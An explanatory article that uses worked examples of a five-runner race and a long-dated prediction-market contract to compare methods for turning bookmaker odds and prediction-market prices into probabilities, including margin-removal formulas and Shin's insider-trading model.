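# Reading Probabilities from Betting Odds and Prediction-Market Prices: Margins, Fees, Longshot Bias and Long Waits

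## Why is a betting price not yet a probability?

Betting odds and prediction-market prices are the terms on which people can bet on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, an election or a scientific milestone. A bookmaker publishes odds and takes bets from customers. A prediction market is an exchange where customers trade contracts with each other that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. In both cases, the less likely an outcome is, the more a winning bet on it pays per unit staked, so a reader can infer a probability from the odds or price.

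Prediction-market exchanges encourage people to read prices as probabilities. Polymarket's user guide, *Prices & Orderbook*, includes the heading "Prices Are Probabilities", and Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives much the same account. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025, and *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026) reports that they have promoted its markets to viewers ever since. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, experts cited in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) worried that voters would trust the live odds too much and allege fraud when results differed.

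A price partly reflects the chance of an event, but it also includes the seller's cut and other factors unrelated to that chance. For an unlikely event, these can be as large as the chance itself.

### Decimal odds and the bookmaker's margin

Decimal odds are the total a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. At odds of 5, a winning one-euro bet returns five euros, four of them profit. (British bookmakers write the same odds as 4/1, American ones as +400.) A bettor who makes many one-euro bets at these odds breaks even by winning one fifth of them. This break-even rate, one divided by the decimal odds, is the raw probability. If bookmakers offered fair odds, on which customers broke even on average, the raw probability would be the bookmaker's own estimate of the chance and would need no correction.

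Bookmakers have to make a living, however. The economist Karl Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin*, writes every quote as

decimal odds = (1 − m) / p

where p is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance and m is the margin, the share of stakes the bookmaker expects to keep. With a chance of 25% and a margin of 8%, the odds come out at 3.68 instead of the fair 4, and the raw probability at 27.2%. Nobody can undo this from one quote, because it is a single equation with two unknowns.

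The full set of odds on an event supplies one more fact, which is that the true probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. Suppose the bookmaker applies the same margin to every outcome. Each raw probability then equals p / (1 − m), and adding them up gives the booksum, B:

B = 1 / (1 − m), and so m = 1 − 1/B

The overround is the amount by which B exceeds 1. Whelan instead uses the term for the whole sum, B, so an overround of "1.10" in one source and one of "10%" in another describe the same odds.

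Many online calculators treat the overround as the margin, which Whelan singles out as a common error. With a booksum of 1.10, the overround is 10%, but the margin is 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.1%, because the margin is a share of the money staked. For example, a customer who covers every outcome to collect exactly €1 whatever happens stakes €1.10 and loses 10 cents, which is 10% of the money returned but 9.1% of the money staked. The difference is small at low margins, but at a booksum of 1.5 the margin is 33%, not 50%.

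A five-runner race is a useful test case because it has one heavy favourite (an outcome the market prices as likely) and several longshots (outcomes priced as unlikely).

| Runner | Decimal odds | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 0.893 |
| B | 5 | 0.200 |
| C | 20 | 0.050 |
| D | 30 | 0.033 |
| E | 40 | 0.025 |
| Booksum | | 1.201 |

The overround is 20.1%, and the formula gives a margin of 16.7%. The raw probabilities must be reduced by a total of about 20 percentage points to sum to 1, but the table does not show how much to take from each runner. The choice can make a large difference to the outsiders, because runners C, D and E have a combined raw probability of about 0.108, roughly half the excess.

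### When the margin differs between outcomes

A customer who backs every runner in the right proportions is certain to lose the share 1 − 1/B of the total stake, whatever the true chances are. For a customer who backs one runner, that share is the expected loss only if bets on all runners have the same expected loss. Economists call a market with this property strongly efficient, a term from a 1988 paper by Richard Thaler and William Ziemba.

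Suppose a bookmaker prices a match in which the favourite has a 90% chance, and takes a margin of 2% on the favourite and 20% on the longshot. The odds are about 1.09 and 8, the booksum is 1.043, and the formula gives a margin of 4.2%. But a customer who stakes the same amount on each side loses 11% on average. The formula gives a lower figure because it weights each outcome's margin roughly by that outcome's chance, so the favourite's 2% margin gets most of the weight.

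Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, compared the formula with results from 84,230 European football matches and 58,112 professional tennis matches. In football, the formula predicted an average loss of 6.5% across all available bets, and the actual loss was 7.8%. In tennis, it predicted 5.4%, and the actual loss was 7.4%. They also sorted the bets into ten groups by estimated chance of winning. Football bets lost 17% of stakes in the least likely group and 2% in the most likely group. Tennis bets lost 23% and 3%, respectively.

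These averages give every bet equal weight, which assumes that customers spread their money evenly. Hegarty and Whelan support this assumption with evidence from American sports that favourites and longshots attract similar numbers of bets. A bookmaker whose customers mostly backed favourites would keep a share closer to the formula's. This hardly matters for reading probabilities, because no single margin, however well estimated, can describe both the 17% and the 2% ends of the range.

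Longshots win less often than their prices imply and favourites win more often, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. The psychologist Richard Griffith first described it in 1949 in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*. The American racetracks he studied ran pool betting, in which the track takes a cut of all the money staked (13% on average in these data) and the holders of winning tickets share the rest. Griffith grouped horses by their odds, corrected for the track's cut, and checked how many had won. Bettors ranked the horses well, but they put too much money on horses with less than about a 16% chance of winning and too little on the others.

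Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that bets on American racehorses at 100/1 or longer returned about −61%, compared with −5.5% for backing the favourite in every race. Economists still disagree about why longshots do so much worse.

### Contracts that pay one dollar

A prediction market quotes prices instead of odds. A YES contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO contract does the reverse. The exchange pays holders of the winning side at settlement, after it has determined the outcome. The price in dollars is the raw probability. Buying a contract at 25 cents is equivalent to betting at decimal odds of 4.

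A YES and a NO contract together always pay one dollar, because exactly one of them wins. Polymarket's *How Positions Work* explains that a locked dollar backs each pair. Any user can split a dollar into a YES and a NO, or merge the two back into a dollar without waiting for the outcome. Trades also create new pairs. If one person bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO, the exchange locks away the combined dollar and gives each bidder a contract. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same arrangement.

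An offer to buy NO at 40 cents is also an offer to sell YES at 60. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay for a contract, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, YES has a bid of 71 cents and an ask of 74, and the same two offers give NO a bid of 26 and an ask of 29.

A maker posts an offer and waits, and a taker accepts it, as Kalshi's *Makers and Takers* explains. The taker accepts a worse price to get the contract at once, while the maker hopes for a better price and may never trade.

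Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a Kalshi market from May 2025 on whether monthly American inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. A taker could buy YES at 32 cents or NO at 72 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.04 and paid back exactly $1, so the booksum was above 1 even though the exchange had no bookmaker, and the makers stood to collect the difference. The "price" of YES could also mean several things. It had a bid of 28 cents, an ask of 32 and a last trade at 28. Kalshi displayed the last trade as a percentage, 28%. Polymarket displays the midpoint between bid and ask unless the spread exceeds 10 cents, so it would have shown 30% for the same offers.

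A contract on an unlikely event might have a bid of 2 cents, an ask of 4 cents and four years to run until settlement. Under Polymarket's rule, the screen would show 3%. A taker can buy YES at 4 cents or NO at 98, so the booksum is 1.02, much lower than the horse race's 1.201. But a buyer of YES still pays twice what a seller receives, and these quotes are as consistent with a 2% chance as with a 4% chance.

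### Calibration and log-odds

To find out whether prices work as probabilities, researchers compare them with outcomes. A set of prices is well calibrated if the events happen as often as the prices imply, so that contracts at 60 cents pay out about 60% of the time. Bürgi and colleagues point out that Kalshi, by showing its prices as percentages, implies that they are well calibrated. Calibration is a property of a set of prices, so a single 3-cent contract that pays out doesn't show whether 3% was right. Even a hundred independent, perfectly calibrated 3-cent contracts could easily produce one payout or five. Checking the calibration of prices for unlikely events therefore requires a great many contracts.

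Much of this work uses log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 97% has +3.48 and 3% has −3.48. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so a correction made on it can never produce a probability below 0% or above 100%. The scale also spreads out probabilities near 0%, which sit close together on the percentage scale.

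The calibration slope is the number that a price's log-odds must be multiplied by to match how often events happened. A slope of 1 means the prices need no adjustment. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, as in the favourite-longshot bias. For instance, a slope of 1.2 leaves a price of 50 cents at 50%, raises 97 cents to 98.5% and lowers 3 cents to about 1.5%.

### What separates the price from the chance

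Several distortions can make the four-year contract's 3% price differ from the probability of the event. The most visible are trading costs, where the spread and any exchange fee take the place of a bookmaker's margin. The favourite-longshot bias may also have pushed the price up, if traders in such contracts behave like racetrack bettors.

A long wait for settlement is another reason a price can differ from a probability. Someone who buys NO at 98 cents must tie up the money for four years to gain 2 cents, and will compare that gain with what the money could earn elsewhere. The usual measure of this is the discount factor, D, which is the value today of a dollar guaranteed to be paid at settlement.

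The last distortion arises because a contract pays in only one outcome, and a dollar may be worth more or less to its owner in that outcome than in the other. A dollar paid out during a financial collapse, for example, may be worth more than one paid out in normal times. The state premium is the part of the price that reflects this difference. It would remain even if trading were free, contracts settled the next day and every trader judged the chances perfectly.

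Any of these can make a 3-cent price misleading, even when it is small. Suppose they add up to two percentage points. If a contract shows 52% and the true chance is 50%, the price overstates the chance by a twenty-fifth and the log-odds are off by 0.08, which would change few decisions. If a contract shows 3% and the true chance is 1%, the price is three times the true chance, the log-odds are off by 1.12, and the true odds against the event are 99 to 1 rather than the roughly 32 to 1 implied by the price.

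To make the same comparison in money, suppose a firm faces a possible loss of $10 million and wants to know what full protection is worth, ignoring any extra it would pay for certainty. At a 52% chance of loss, the expected loss is $5.2 million, and at 50% it is $5 million, so the firm would buy protection for $4 million in either case. At 3% the expected loss is $300,000, and at 1% it is $100,000, so the firm should buy protection for $200,000 if the chance is 3% but not if it is 1%.

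## Which formulas remove the margin using the odds alone?

Someone who has only the odds for a single event has to guess how the bookmaker spread the margin across the outcomes. Four simple formulas are in use, and each is correct for a different way of spreading it. Each contains one unknown number, chosen so that the corrected probabilities sum to 1. A fifth formula, Shin's, starts from a theory about bettors with inside information. Below, r is an outcome's raw probability, p is its corrected probability, n is the number of outcomes and B is the booksum, which is 1.201 in the five-runner race.

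### Proportional: divide by the booksum

The simplest correction divides every raw probability by the same number:

p = r / B

In the race, dividing runner A's 0.893 by 1.201 gives 74.3%. The other four runners get 16.7%, 4.2%, 2.8% and 2.1%. The calculation needs no trial and error and can't produce a negative number. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, call it the most common approach.

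The formula is exact if every outcome carries the same margin, because each raw probability is then the bookmaker's own estimate multiplied by B. Whelan stresses that dividing by B in this case recovers everything that went into the odds, so it is not an ad hoc fix.

The condition often fails. In Hegarty and Whelan's football data, the bets least likely to win lost 17% of stakes and the most likely lost 2%. When longshots carry the larger margin, the proportional formula subtracts too little from their probabilities and too much from the favourite's. In the race, it subtracts 15 percentage points from A and only 0.4 from E. It also leaves the ratio between any two runners' probabilities unchanged. B is four times as likely as C both before and after the correction, so if the odds overstate C's chance relative to B's, the formula doesn't correct that error.

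### Additive: subtract an equal share of the overround

The additive formula takes the same number of percentage points from every outcome:

p = r − (B − 1) / n

The race has an overround of 20.1 points and five runners, so each runner loses 4.02 points. A falls to 85.3%, B to 16.0% and C to 1.0%. D and E fall to −0.7% and −1.5%, which can't be probabilities because they are negative.

The additive formula gives a runner a negative probability when its decimal odds are longer than n / (B − 1). That threshold is 24.9 here, so C's probability, at odds of 20, stays just above zero. *Adjusting Bookmaker's Odds to Allow for Overround* (2017), by Stephen Clarke, Stephanie Kovalchik and Martin Ingram, gives a six-outcome example in which the raw probabilities run from 87% down to 2% and 1%, and the formula turns the last two into −2.2% and −3.2%.

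*Bookmaker Overround*, a post on the sports statistics blog Matter of Stats, gives a reason a bookmaker might price this way. Suppose a bookmaker thinks a team has a 60% chance of winning but wants protection in case the true chance is as high as 65%. It can offer odds of 1.54, which are fair for a 65% chance. If it wants the same protection, in percentage points, on every outcome, all the raw probabilities are too high by the same amount and the additive formula is exact.

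Matter of Stats points to two patterns that fit this account. The overround tends to be larger when an event has more possible outcomes, as it would if the bookmaker added a cushion to each one. In the two-team markets of the betting company TAB, the overround also tended to shrink as the game approached, when there was less time for an injury or a change in the weather to upset the estimates. But neither pattern shows that the cushion is the same size for a longshot as for a favourite, and a bookmaker who gives a horse a 0.5% chance has little reason to insure against the true chance being 4.5%.

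The formula causes less trouble when the outcomes are closer together. The post's example is a league title with four teams at 2.25, 3.25, 3.50 and 9.00. The proportional formula gives the favourite 39% and the last team 10%, and the additive formula gives them 41% and 7%. (The post prints 10% for the last team in both cases, but its own formula gives 7%.)

An obvious fix for the race is to set the probabilities of D and E to zero and share the excess among the other three runners. This lowers C's probability from 1.0% to 0.2% and gives D and E no chance of winning, even though the bookmaker still offers odds of 30 and 40 on them.

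### Odds-ratio: divide the odds by one constant

"Odds" in this formula's name means the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. The formula divides every outcome's raw odds by the same constant, c:

p / (1 − p) = (1 / c) × r / (1 − r)

Solving for p gives

p = r / (r + c × (1 − r))

In *Convert Between Bookmaker Odds and Probabilities*, the manual for a free software package, Lindstrøm (2023) credits this formula to a 2015 article by Keith Cheung.

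With more than two outcomes, the easiest way to find c is by trial. If c is 1, the race's probabilities are unchanged and sum to 1.201. If c is 2, they sum to 0.973, so the right value lies in between. At 1.8 the sum is 1.006, and at 1.83 it is 1.0004. The solution is about 1.832, which gives the five runners probabilities of 82.0%, 12.0%, 2.8%, 1.8% and 1.4%.

The formula is exact if the bookmaker pays the same fraction of the fair profit on every outcome. A winning one-euro bet on B earns a profit of 4 euros. The formula implies that a fair profit would be 7.33 euros, so the bookmaker pays 55% of it, and it implies the same 55% for A and E. The expected loss is still larger on E than on A, because the bookmaker's cut comes only out of the profit, which is a small part of the payout on A but almost all of the payout on E.

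Dividing the odds by 1.832 subtracts 0.61 from every runner's log-odds, so no probability can turn negative. A possible weakness of the odds-ratio formula is that it reduces all longshots by nearly the same factor. When r is small, p is close to r / c, so the formula treats C, D and E almost as the proportional formula would, except that it divides by about 1.8 instead of 1.2. If a horse at 40 is much more overpriced than a horse at 20, the formula will miss most of the difference.

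### Power: raise each raw probability to one exponent

The power formula is

p = r^k

with the same exponent k for every outcome. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and the proportional reduction is greatest for the smallest numbers. This gives the formula its strong effect on longshots.

Writers usually cite Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) for the power formula, as Goto and colleagues do, but the formula is older. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, used it to turn eight bookmakers' odds on 8,999 English football matches into forecasts, and they credit it to Victor Khutsishvili. The 2008 conference version of their paper used the proportional formula instead. According to Lindstrøm, Buchdahl calls the power formula "logarithmic" in a betting guide.

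Vovk and Zhdanov also explain why exactly one exponent works. At k = 0 every outcome has a value of 1, so the sum equals the number of outcomes. As k increases, the sum falls steadily towards zero, so it passes through 1 exactly once. If the booksum is above 1, the exponent must also be above 1.

They found the exponent k by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. For the race, the sum is 1.201 at k = 1 and 0.841 at k = 2. It is 0.954 at 1.5 and 1.049 at 1.25, so k lies between those two values. At 1.375 the sum is 0.997, and a few more steps give k = 1.367. The corrected probabilities are 85.6%, 11.1%, 1.7%, 1.0% and 0.65%.

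Vovk and Zhdanov give a shortcut for small overrounds. They multiply each raw probability by the natural logarithm of its decimal odds, add up the results, and divide the overround by this total to get k − 1. For the race, the shortcut gives k = 1.26, well below 1.367, because the 20% overround is too large. Most of the overrounds in Vovk and Zhdanov's football data were between 5% and 15%. Lindstrøm warns that the package's equation solver, used for both the odds-ratio and power formulas, sometimes finds no solution until the user adjusts its settings.

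The exponent implies that the expected loss keeps growing as the odds lengthen. Each time the raw probability halves, the corrected one falls by 61%. With this race's exponent, a horse at decimal odds of 1,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 12,600, and a bet on it would lose 92% of the stake on average. The odds-ratio formula caps the expected loss at 45%, but this formula has no such cap, so its results for very unlikely outcomes depend heavily on whether one exponent holds across the whole range. This can't be checked from the odds, because A and B almost entirely determine the exponent in this race.

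Goto and colleagues checked this assumption on football matches. They fitted an exponent to past results for each of five bookmakers and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The proportional formula implies a best exponent of 1, and the power formula implies that the probabilities sum to 1 before rescaling. The best exponents were between 1.06 and 1.15, and the sums before rescaling averaged between 0.95 and 0.98, so neither assumption held exactly.

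### How far apart are the answers?

| Runner | Decimal odds | Raw | Proportional | Additive | Odds-ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 89.3% | 74.3% | 85.3% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| B | 5 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| C | 20 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| D | 30 | 3.3% | 2.8% | −0.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| E | 40 | 2.5% | 2.1% | −1.5% | 1.4% | 0.65% |

Excluding the additive formula, the highest estimate for A is only 15% above the lowest, while the highest for E is more than three times the lowest. The fair decimal odds on E would be 48 under the proportional formula, 72 under the odds-ratio formula and 155 under the power formula. All three formulas use the same odds and produce probabilities that sum to 1, so we can't choose between them from the bookmaker's odds alone.

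The agreement on A is also less reassuring if you care about the chance of the favourite losing, which is 25.7% by the proportional formula and 14.4% by the power formula.

Another way to compare the formulas is to ask what they imply about the bookmaker. If a formula's probabilities are correct, then a bettor on each runner should lose, on average, the following share of the stake:

| Runner | Proportional | Additive | Odds-ratio | Power |
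|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| B | 17% | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| C | 17% | 80% | 44% | 67% |
| D | 17% | over 100% | 45% | 71% |
| E | 17% | over 100% | 45% | 74% |

The additive formula breaks down here because it implies a loss of more than the whole stake, which is impossible. The power formula's 74% loss on a horse at 40 also looks severe, since Snowberg and Wolfers found an average loss of about 61% on American racehorses at 100/1 or longer. The proportional formula's 17% loss on a heavy favourite is about three times the 5.5% they found for favourites. These comparisons are rough, because the American bets went into pools with a different cut, but they suggest that the true losses for a race like this lie somewhere between the power and proportional formulas' figures.

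The answers can also depend on how the bookmaker groups the outcomes. Suppose the bookmaker replaces C, D and E with a single entry, "any other runner", at odds of 9.23, which keeps the booksum at 1.201. The proportional formula gives the three outsiders a combined chance of 9.0% either way. Merging them into one entry raises their combined chance from 6.0% to 6.2% under the odds-ratio formula, and from 3.3% to 4.4% under the power formula. It is therefore worth checking whether an unlikely entry covers one possibility or several before applying the power formula to it.

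### The equal-profitability method

Goto and colleagues propose another formula that uses only the odds. They assume that a bookmaker wants the same profit whatever happens, which requires stakes in proportion to the raw probabilities. In the race, if customers stake €89.29 on A, €20 on B, €5 on C, €3.33 on D and €2.50 on E, the bookmaker takes in €120.12 and pays out €100 whichever horse wins.

The next step borrows the standard error, a statistical measure of how far an estimated proportion is likely to be from the true one. For a proportion r estimated from N independent observations, it is the square root of r(1 − r) / N. Goto and colleagues treat the bets on an outcome as the observations. Since the number of bets is proportional to r, the r cancels, and the standard error becomes the square root of 1 − r, up to a constant that makes no difference. The formula lowers every raw probability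 by the same number of standard errors, z:

p = r − z × √(1 − r)

where z is the overround divided by the sum of all the square roots. The bookmaker is then supposed to be equally confident, for each outcome, that the odds will not give bettors a long-term profit.

The statistical reasoning is loose, because a thousand bets on one horse don't measure its chance of winning the way a thousand runnings of the race would. But the formula can still be useful if bookmakers happen to spread their margins in this pattern. Compared with the additive formula, it subtracts much less from a strong favourite, whose square root is small, and slightly more from longshots, whose square roots are all close to 1.

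It therefore has the same problem with longshots as the additive formula. In the race, the square roots are 0.327, 0.894, 0.975, 0.983 and 0.987, which sum to 4.167, so z is 0.0483. A loses 1.6 points, B loses 4.3 and the others lose 4.7 to 4.8 each. The results are 87.7%, 15.7%, 0.3%, −1.4% and −2.3%.

If any outcome's estimate is zero or negative, the method uses the proportional formula for every outcome instead. For this race, that gives 74.3%, 16.7%, 4.2%, 2.8% and 2.1%. A's estimate changes from the highest of any formula here to the lowest.

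This switch can make the probabilities jump. If A's odds were 1.25 and the other runners' odds stayed the same, the formula would barely work, giving A 78.9% and E 0.005%, or about 1 in 21,000. If A's odds then shortened to 1.24, E's result would turn negative and the method would fall back. A's probability would drop to 72.3%, even though the bookmaker had made A a stronger favourite. E's would rise more than 400-fold, to 2.2%.

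Football odds rarely trigger the switch. Goto and colleagues report that the formula worked without it more than 99.9% of the time in their data, which cover 90,014 matches and five bookmakers. A football match has only three possible outcomes, and they are seldom as unlikely as a win for a horse at odds of 40. The method needs more care in a race with a high overround and several outsiders.

### The two-outcome contract

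All five formulas also work on the four-year contract, whose raw probabilities are 0.04 for YES and 0.98 for NO. No bookmaker set these prices, so the formulas' assumptions about how a bookmaker spreads the margin apply only loosely.

| Formula | Probability of YES |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.9% |
| Additive | 3.0% |
| Odds-ratio | 2.8% |
| Power | 2.3% |
| Equal-profitability | 2.3% |

For a two-outcome contract, the additive result is always the midpoint between the bid and the ask, because the overround equals the spread and the formula subtracts half of it from the ask. The proportional formula takes 96% of the excess from NO, so its result for YES stays close to the full asking price. For an unlikely event, this amounts to assuming that the seller of YES adds almost no margin.

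## What does Shin's method assume about informed bettors?

Most of the formulas above start from a pattern in the bookmaker's margin. The economist Hyun Song Shin instead assumed that some customers know more than the bookmaker, and worked out which odds would best protect it from them.

The idea came partly from horse racing. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, traces it to a 1985 article by Nicholas Crafts, who described poorly paid stable staff topping up their wages by betting on horses that had never raced or were returning from injury.

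Shin developed the theory in three papers. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, derived a "square root rule", under which the ratio of two horses' prices is the square root of the ratio of their chances. If one horse has a 70% chance and the other 30%, the first is 2.33 times as likely to win but its price is only 1.53 times as high. Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, built a different model, the source of the formula now in use. Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, estimated the amount of insider betting from British odds.

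### How the bookmaker sets the odds

In the 1992 model, a share z of all the money comes from insiders who already know the winner and back it. The rest comes from ordinary customers, whose bets as a group match the true chances, so a horse with a 20% chance of winning attracts 20% of their money. Each ordinary customer is certain of their pick and will accept almost any odds. The bookmaker knows the true chances but can't tell who the insiders are, and it sets the odds before anyone bets.

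Suppose a horse with chance p wins, and total stakes are 1. The bookmaker must pay all the insiders and the ordinary customers who backed that horse, whose combined stakes are z + (1 − z)p. This happens with probability p, and the decimal odds are 1/r, so the expected payout on the horse is

[z p + (1 − z) p²] / r

The bookmaker wants to minimise the total of these payouts. Because its customers will accept almost any odds, it would return winners' stakes and nothing more if it could. Shin therefore caps the booksum, and justifies the cap by supposing that bookmakers bid for a monopoly licence, which goes to the one offering the lowest booksum. Under the cap, the bookmaker can only shorten one horse's odds by lengthening another's. The total payout is smallest when each raw probability is proportional to the square root of the bracketed term.

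Shin also assumes that the bidding drives the bookmaker's expected profit to zero. This fixes the remaining constant at the square root of the booksum:

r = √B × √(z p + (1 − z) p²)

With no insiders, this reduces to r = p and the odds are fair. If z is 5%, insiders account for 6% of the expected payout on a horse with an 80% chance of winning, but 84% on a horse with a 1% chance. Insiders stake the same share of the money whichever horse is going to win, but ordinary customers bet very little on a longshot, so insiders collect most of the payout when one wins. The bookmaker therefore shortens the odds on longshots the most.

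### From the odds back to probabilities

Squaring both sides and dividing by B gives a quadratic equation in p. Its positive solution, in the form used by Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, is

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) r²/B) − z] / (2(1 − z))

The value of z must make the probabilities sum to 1. Shin estimated an average z across many races. Whelan credits Michael Cain, David Law and David Peel with showing how to find z for a single event from the odds alone.

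Adding up the formula over all n outcomes and setting the total to 1 gives a rule for improving a guess at z:

new z = [sum of √(z² + 4(1 − z) r²/B) − 2] / (n − 2)

For the five-runner race, if the first guess for z is zero, the square roots add up to 2.192, so the new z is 0.192 / 3, or 0.064. Repeating the step gives 0.070, 0.073 and 0.074, and z settles at 0.075.

| Runner | Decimal odds | Power | Shin | Average loss implied by Shin |
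|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 85.6% | 80.7% | 10% |
| B | 5 | 11.1% | 15.3% | 23% |
| C | 20 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 56% |
| D | 30 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 67% |
| E | 40 | 0.65% | 0.64% | 74% |

Shin's formula and the power formula give the longest shot almost the same probability. The power formula gives the favourite five percentage points more than Shin's does, and B accounts for most of the offsetting reduction. It implies that B's backers lose 45% of their stakes on average, compared with 23% under Shin's.

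With these figures, the model's bookmaker breaks even on average. Of every €100 staked, insiders contribute about €7.50 and collect an average of €20.20, while ordinary customers contribute €92.50 and collect €79.80. The bookmaker's result in a single race varies widely, because it pays out €92 if A wins and €324 if E wins.

### With two outcomes, Shin's formula is the additive formula

When an event has only two outcomes, z drops out of the calculation. Write the pricing rule for each outcome as r²/B = z p + (1 − z) p², and subtract the second equation from the first. The left side becomes (r₁² − r₂²)/B, which equals r₁ − r₂ because the booksum is r₁ + r₂. On the right side, p₁² − p₂² equals p₁ − p₂ because the probabilities sum to 1, so the terms containing z cancel. What remains is

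p₁ − p₂ = r₁ − r₂

The correction doesn't change the gap between the two probabilities, so it must subtract the same amount from each, which makes it the additive formula. It can't produce a negative probability here as long as both decimal odds are above 1.

For the four-year contract, Shin's formula therefore gives YES the same 3.0% as the additive formula. The rule for updating z fails here because it divides by n − 2, which is zero. However, once the probabilities are known, z can be calculated directly from the pricing rule, which gives 2.3%.

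Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan (2025), in *A family of solutions related to Shin's model for probability forecasts*, derived versions of Shin's method that need no repeated guessing. The version that Goto and colleagues tested treats each outcome in turn as a two-outcome event: either that outcome happens or one of the others does. It calculates a separate z and probability for each outcome, then divides the probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1.

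The two-outcome result shows that this version subtracts half the overround from each raw probability and rescales the results, as long as every raw probability is more than half the overround. Football odds nearly always meet this condition. In the race, half the overround is 10.06%, and the raw probabilities of C, D and E are all lower. This version gives the five runners 83.0%, 10.4%, 4.3%, 1.5% and 0.8%, so C's chance is about twice what Shin's own formula gives. If C's odds were 11 instead of 20, C would get 17.7% and B only 7.5%, even though the bookmaker rates B as much more likely to win. This version is therefore unsafe for events with a high overround and several outsiders.

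### Does z measure insider betting?

Taken literally, a z of 0.075 means that 7.5% of the money on the race came from people who knew the winner. Researchers have often read z as an estimate of insider trading.

Whelan argues that this reading depends on the assumption that bookmakers make zero profit. In practice they have to pay for staff and advertising, and Flutter, which owns Paddy Power, reported keeping 11.8% of sports stakes in Britain and Ireland in 2023. Shin's formula does not allow for such a margin, so it attributes the whole overround to insiders. For an evenly matched contest with a booksum of 1.05 and no insiders, it gives a z of exactly 5%.

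The estimated share of insider money is no more informative when insiders are actually betting. Suppose the 1992 model is correct except that the booksum is fixed at 1.05, and the favourite has a 90% chance of winning. As the true share of insider money rises from zero to 10%, the estimated share falls from 5.6% to 5.4%.

When all n outcomes are equally likely, the pricing rule simplifies to

z = (B − 1) / (n − 1)

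In that case z is the overround divided by one less than the number of outcomes. Real contests are uneven, but this rule still comes close to the averages in Whelan's data, which cover the same football and tennis matches as Hegarty and Whelan's study of margins. Football has three outcomes and an average overround of 6.9%, so the rule gives a z of 3.5%, which matches the actual average. Tennis has two outcomes and an average overround of 5.8%, so the rule gives 5.8%, and the actual average is 5.9%. Tennis has the higher z despite its lower overround, mainly because it has fewer outcomes.

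Across individual matches, the correlation between z and the overround is 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. Average z is lowest in the English Premier League, at 2.4%, and highest in the Scottish fourth tier, at 4.7%. Inside information may be easier to get in small leagues, but Whelan points out that research also costs more per euro staked there and that bookmakers compete less for the business. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because z and the overround would also rise together if insiders caused the overround, as they do in Shin's model.

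A clearer reason for doubt is that z depends on how outcomes are grouped. If the bookmaker merges C, D and E into one entry without changing the booksum, z rises from 7.5% to 11.7%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the race. The outsiders' combined chance also rises, from 3.9% to 5.8%, a larger jump than under the power formula.

Another objection is that bookmakers facing so many insiders couldn't profit from close matches. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, generalised the 1991 model so that ordinary customers' beliefs are within six percentage points of the true chance, and they stop betting when the odds are poor. If insiders supply 2.5% of the money, the bookmaker can make a profit only on matches where the favourite has more than a 67% chance of winning. If they supply 5%, that rises to 85%. Bookmakers do offer odds on close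 matches, which is hard to reconcile with average z values of 3.5% and 5.9%. But the model's bookmaker can't change its odds once betting starts or turn away customers who keep winning. Real bookmakers do both, so they could stay profitable with more insiders than the model allows.

It seems unlikely that a z of 3.5% reflects a larger group of insiders who are better informed but not certain of the winner. That z is also consistent with 35% of the money coming from people who know the winner one time in ten and otherwise bet like everyone else, but Whelan calculates that such people would have earned about 11% per bet on the football matches. That is several times the 1% to 3% that StarLizard, the betting firm run by the well-known gambler Tony Bloom, reportedly aims for.

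Insiders may matter more in racing, the sport Shin had in mind. In *Optimal Determination of Bookmakers' Betting Odds*, Fingleton and Waldron (1996) modelled 1,696 Irish races from 1993, allowing for bookmakers' costs and monopoly profits. They attributed up to 4% of turnover to those costs and profits, and estimated that informed customers placed between 3.1% and 3.7% of bets. Their estimate does not require the zero-profit assumption, but it still depends on their model of how bookmakers set odds.

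### Can the formula work if the story is wrong?

Goto and colleagues tested Shin's assumption in another way. They reasoned that if a low booksum means few insiders, the odds in low-booksum markets should be less accurate, because fewer insiders are shortening the odds on the eventual winner. For each of five bookmakers and each football season, they compared the average booksum with the accuracy of the converted probabilities, measured by log-loss, a penalty that is larger when the actual result was given a lower probability. Under Shin's formula, the correlation was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

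This is weak evidence against Shin. In the 1992 model, the bookmaker knows the true chances and sets the odds before the insiders bet, so their bets never make the odds more accurate. The model therefore doesn't predict the relationship that the test failed to find. The comparison also uses only about 60 pairs of averages, and some seasons are harder to predict than others.

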